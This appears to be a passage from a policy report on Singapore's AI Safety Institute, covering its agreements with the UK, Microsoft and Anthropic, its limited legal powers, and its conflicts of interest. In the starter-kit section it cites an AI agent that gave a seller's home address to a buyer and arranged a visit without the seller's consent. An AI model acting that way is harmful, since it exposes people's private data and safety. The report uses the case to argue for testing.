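| Anthropic, 14 October 2026 | MDDI and Anthropic | Technical exchanges to evaluate models, building skills, responsible adoption | None specified | No priority access to unreleased models |

The British agreement gives the institute the clearest role. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and UK sign agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance*, it covers exchanges between IMDA, the DTC, Britain's technology department and the British institute, and plans for frameworks for sharing information and intellectual property. MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* presents it as part of a digital partnership that already included a 2022 trade agreement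 and five MOUs. Neither government could promise access to private companies' models, but Singapore could still learn something about models it cannot test itself if the British institute is free to share its findings.

The Microsoft agreement followed a cybersecurity scare. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers, and it gave the model only to a limited group of firms. IMDA told Lee that earlier access would help "trusted partners" to strengthen their defences. It also acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading developer of frontier models, the most advanced kind. However, Microsoft has its own models and offers others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through its cloud service. This could make it easier to test models already on sale, but Microsoft would presumably need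 the developer's permission to let Singapore test an unreleased one.

Microsoft signed its agreement in Singapore with IMDA, although it signed similar agreements directly with the British and American safety institutes. This fits IMDA's role of representing Singapore's institute to outsiders.

When Anthropic announced its agreement, its co-founder Ben Mann said that working with safety institutes in Singapore and elsewhere was important because nobody really knows what a new model can do when the company trains it. Chng Kai Fong, the ministry's permanent secretary, talked mostly about getting more companies and government agencies to use AI.

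Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said on the same day that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. Any organisation can apply for access through the company's cyberverification programme, so in this respect the agreement gives the government only what a private firm could also request. This seriously limits what the institute can do, because testing a model after its release can help users and improve the next version, but cannot find dangers before the model reaches the public.

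### From joint tests to a guide for companies

On the day of the Anthropic agreement, IMDA published a guide to testing AI agents. The guide is the best recent example of the institute's research informing government policy.

The research began with joint tests by several countries' safety institutes. In their third exercise, they tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or posed cybersecurity threats, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*. The institutes aimed to develop a common approach to testing frontier models in many languages.

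IMDA then wrote the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), it sets out four steps for organisations that want to use agents:

1. identify the risks
2. design tests for them
3. analyse the results and the logs of what the agent did
4. keep monitoring and retesting

The guide tells testers to examine everything an agent does during a task, because a good final result can hide a harmful step. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent handling an online sale. It gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

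IMDA drew on the institute's work, consultations with more than 20 industry participants, and a programme in which independent firms test companies' AI applications. It is unclear which parts came from the institute. Data leaks are the most obvious overlap, since the institute had already tested for them with South Korea.

Singapore AISI has also taken ideas from IMDA. Its paper *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* adapts the steps from an earlier IMDA starter kit, which covers applications built on language models. The two bodies work so closely together that it's hard to separate the institute's science from IMDA's policy.

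The new guide appears to be non-binding. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes the earlier kit as "voluntary guidelines", and IMDA did not announce any requirement to follow the new guide or any penalty for ignoring it.

The accreditation scheme launched on the same day is meant to help companies find competent testers. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, runs it. Companies in a 2025 testing pilot had asked for something similar, according to the foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). The foundation examines a testing firm's technical skills, operations and finances, and accredits it for one year. The first five firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each is accredited only for particular kinds of testing.

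The institute does some of the research, IMDA writes the guide, IMDA's subsidiary accredits the testers, and private firms test the products. A company that wants to use an agent decides whether to have it tested. If the government made testing compulsory, it would already have a method and a list of approved firms. But both are designed for companies that use AI, and neither lets the institute check a frontier model before its developer releases it.

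### The National AI Council

The most senior body in Singapore's AI policy is the National AI Council, which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced in his budget speech on 12 February 2026. Wong chairs it. Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026) lists six other members:

- Gan Kim Yong, deputy prime minister
- Ong Ye Kung, minister for health
- Josephine Teo, minister for digital development and information
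- Tan See Leng, minister for manpower
- Chee Hong Tat, minister for national development
- Jeffrey Siow, acting minister for transport

The council's three functions are to set the direction of the national AI strategy, commission AI missions in industries with growth potential, and ease regulations and free up resources so that AI projects can move faster. The announcement said that AI should develop "responsibly and safely", but it gave the council no specific safety task and did not mention the institute.

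MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) links the council to the institute indirectly. It lists ten priorities that support the council's ambitions, and one of them includes building up AI testing, assurance and safety. Teo can also raise the institute's work at the council, as IMDA answers to her. The other funder, NRF, was under the Prime Minister when the DTC became the institute. If it still is, the ministers responsible for both funders now sit on the council and could settle the DTC's future budget there.

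The council's membership suggests that its main concern is the economy. K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, was not on the February list. Yet he met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon in October to ask for early warning of serious incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

### What ministers told Parliament about frontier models

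In March 2026, Minister Josephine Teo promised to "progressively strengthen safeguards" for high-risk systems such as frontier models (Teo, 2026, *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*). Two months later, it became clear from the Mythos model that the government could do little to assess such systems.

On 5 May, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that the government had no access to Mythos and could not test it. It was relying on published evaluations, threat intelligence, and what it could learn from AI companies and from partners with access. The ministry said it did not assume it would always get early access to frontier models. It also played down the importance of Mythos, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable abilities and was more widely available.

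An MP had asked who was responsible for assessing such risks. The ministry said that the Cyber Security Agency led this work with other agencies and industry experts. This reply, the government's main public account of its response to Mythos, did not mention the AI Safety Institute. The omission makes some sense, because the immediate danger was to banks, power systems and other critical infrastructure, which the agency already oversees. But Mythos was also a test of the institute's role, since it was a frontier model that had raised international concern about safety.

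In July, Kenneth Tiong asked how Singapore would keep its access to frontier models after the US barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI (2026) replied that such models were useful for advanced research and cybersecurity, but that most users could manage with models already available. It said Singapore should be realistic, because export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access, and would work with several providers to avoid depending on one.

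Having several AI providers is a sensible plan for a country that mainly wants to use AI. A bank can usually wait six months for a better model or buy a slightly weaker one from another company. A safety institute can't work this way because the newest models have the least understood risks, so having several providers helps it only if at least one gives it early access to new models.

### No power to demand access or stop a release

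The institute almost certainly has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay its release. IMDA created it by giving a university research centre a new title, and there seems to be no accompanying law. In describing its own work, Singapore AISI does not claim any power to inspect or approve models.

The government's actions also suggest this. It asked partners about Mythos, and Shanmugam asked the companies for early warning of incidents, saying that countries "have to work with them".

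The Cyber Security Agency has legal power under the Cybersecurity Act to direct the owners of critical infrastructure, for example if they need to fix their systems in response to a threat from AI. But the ministry did not describe this as a power over the companies that develop the AI.

MPs have asked several times whether the government would introduce binding rules for AI. In October 2025, Andre Low asked about new legal powers over AI agents, and MDDI (2025) pointed to existing laws, such as those on personal data and broadcasting. In February 2026, Cai Yinzhou asked how the ministry would audit AI models against its own governance framework, and MDDI (2026) referred to guidelines and testing tools. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the voluntary framework for AI agents into enforceable standards. MDDI (2026) said it would keep monitoring how organisations used agents, but did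 not say what would prompt that change.

The ministry was a little more specific in July, when it said that the case for regulation depended on how people used a technology, what harm it could do and whether existing measures worked (MDDI, 2026). It listed scams, unfair hiring and manipulated election content, all harms from the use of AI, as problems that Singapore's laws already cover or soon will. It did not present any of the laws it listed as a way to inspect a frontier model before release.

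In its May 2026 strategy update, the Government of Singapore said it was assessing the need for "horizontal AI legislation", a law covering AI across all sectors. It prefers to try voluntary measures first and learn from them. In October, the government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reported that a junior minister told Parliament on 4 November that work on safeguards and standards for AI agents was continuing.

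Even a strong law in Singapore would have limited reach, because most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. Singapore could perhaps restrict a model's use within its borders, but it could hardly stop a company from releasing one in California. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Singapore, though a company might stay out of such a small market.

### What aviation-style safeguards would change

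Teo suggested a more ambitious approach on 17 September 2026, in a LinkedIn post comparing AI with civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Thousands of standards and regulations cover how companies build and service aircraft and how airports operate, and people are willing to fly because of them. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote. She named the AI Safety Institute as one of Singapore's existing efforts, along with AI Verify and the governance frameworks.

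Teo's post did not change the law or announce a bill, a date or a new power for the institute. She said safeguards for advanced AI still needed more research and testing.

If Singapore followed the aviation model, the biggest change would be that some tests became compulsory. Someone would have to set the standard, check that companies met it and act when they did not. IMDA or a new regulator would be a more likely choice than a university research centre, which has no experience of enforcement. The institute could supply the tests, much as it contributed to the starter kit, but companies would then have a reason to challenge its results, because those results would have consequences for them.

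Wong has meanwhile sought stronger oversight abroad. On 12 October he called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, 2026). Singapore's own institute has no power to audit. Later that month he proposed an international trial of incident reporting (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Seeking oversight abroad is a reasonable strategy for a small country, because a company that could ignore Singapore would find it much harder to ignore a large group of governments, but it makes progress depend on countries that Singapore does not control.

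### IMDA as promoter and overseer

The institute's structure raises two questions about its independence. No critic seems to have published either question about the institute specifically, and there is no public evidence that commercial interests have changed its work.

IMDA also promotes the AI industry, which raises the question of whether it can oversee safety work properly. In her March speech, Teo said the government would help 10,000 local companies build AI into their business over three years. About 30% of the digital tools on IMDA's platform for small companies already use AI. IMDA's ministry also wants investment from AI developers. MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* announced a partnership in which OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to the country's AI sector. If the institute found a serious fault in an OpenAI model, officials who had worked to attract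 the company might prefer to deal with it quietly.

The government responds that safety and adoption support each other. Ng said IMDA's October measures were meant to help organisations adopt AI "with greater confidence". This argument is convincing for many everyday products. A shop does not want an agent that gives away its customers' addresses, so better testing helps both the business and the public.

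This argument is less convincing when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may be very useful to the companies that pay for it but dangerous for everyone else. IMDA's two jobs could then conflict, and commercial demand for trustworthy products would not resolve the conflict.

IMDA helps to fund the DTC, and a funder can influence which subjects researchers choose and how they present their results without overruling a decision. The arrangement also has advantages. The institute doesn't approve products, so there is no licence for IMDA to grant too easily. The researchers work at a university, and their close relationship with IMDA helps their findings reach policy quickly. There does not appear to be a public rule that lets the DTC publish test results without IMDA's consent. Such a rule would remove much of the doubt about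 IMDA's influence.

### GIC's stake in Anthropic

The Singaporean state helps to examine Anthropic's products and would also gain financially if the company did well, because its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is an investor. According to Koh, GIC first invested in Anthropic in September 2025, as part of a US$13 billion funding round, and led a US$30 billion round in February 2026. Eight months later, the ministry agreed to hold technical exchanges with Anthropic to evaluate its models. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to US$2 trillion.

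There are good reasons not to overstate this. MDDI signed the agreement, and nothing public suggests that GIC had any part in it. Anthropic also works with safety institutes in other countries, so a lenient assessment from Singapore would not protect it from a critical one elsewhere. Singapore has no priority access to unreleased models and no power to block them, so it cannot give Anthropic official clearance that would raise the company's value.

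GIC's interest could even favour careful testing, since a major accident could cost an investor a lot of money. However, an investor would usually want to hear about a dangerous flaw privately, while users and other governments would want the institute to publish it.

The conflict of interest is small now, but it would grow if Singapore made its tests compulsory or other countries began to rely on them. The simplest precaution would be for the institute to disclose GIC's investment in Anthropic whenever it publishes an evaluation of a Claude model, and to state whether anyone outside the testing team approved the text.
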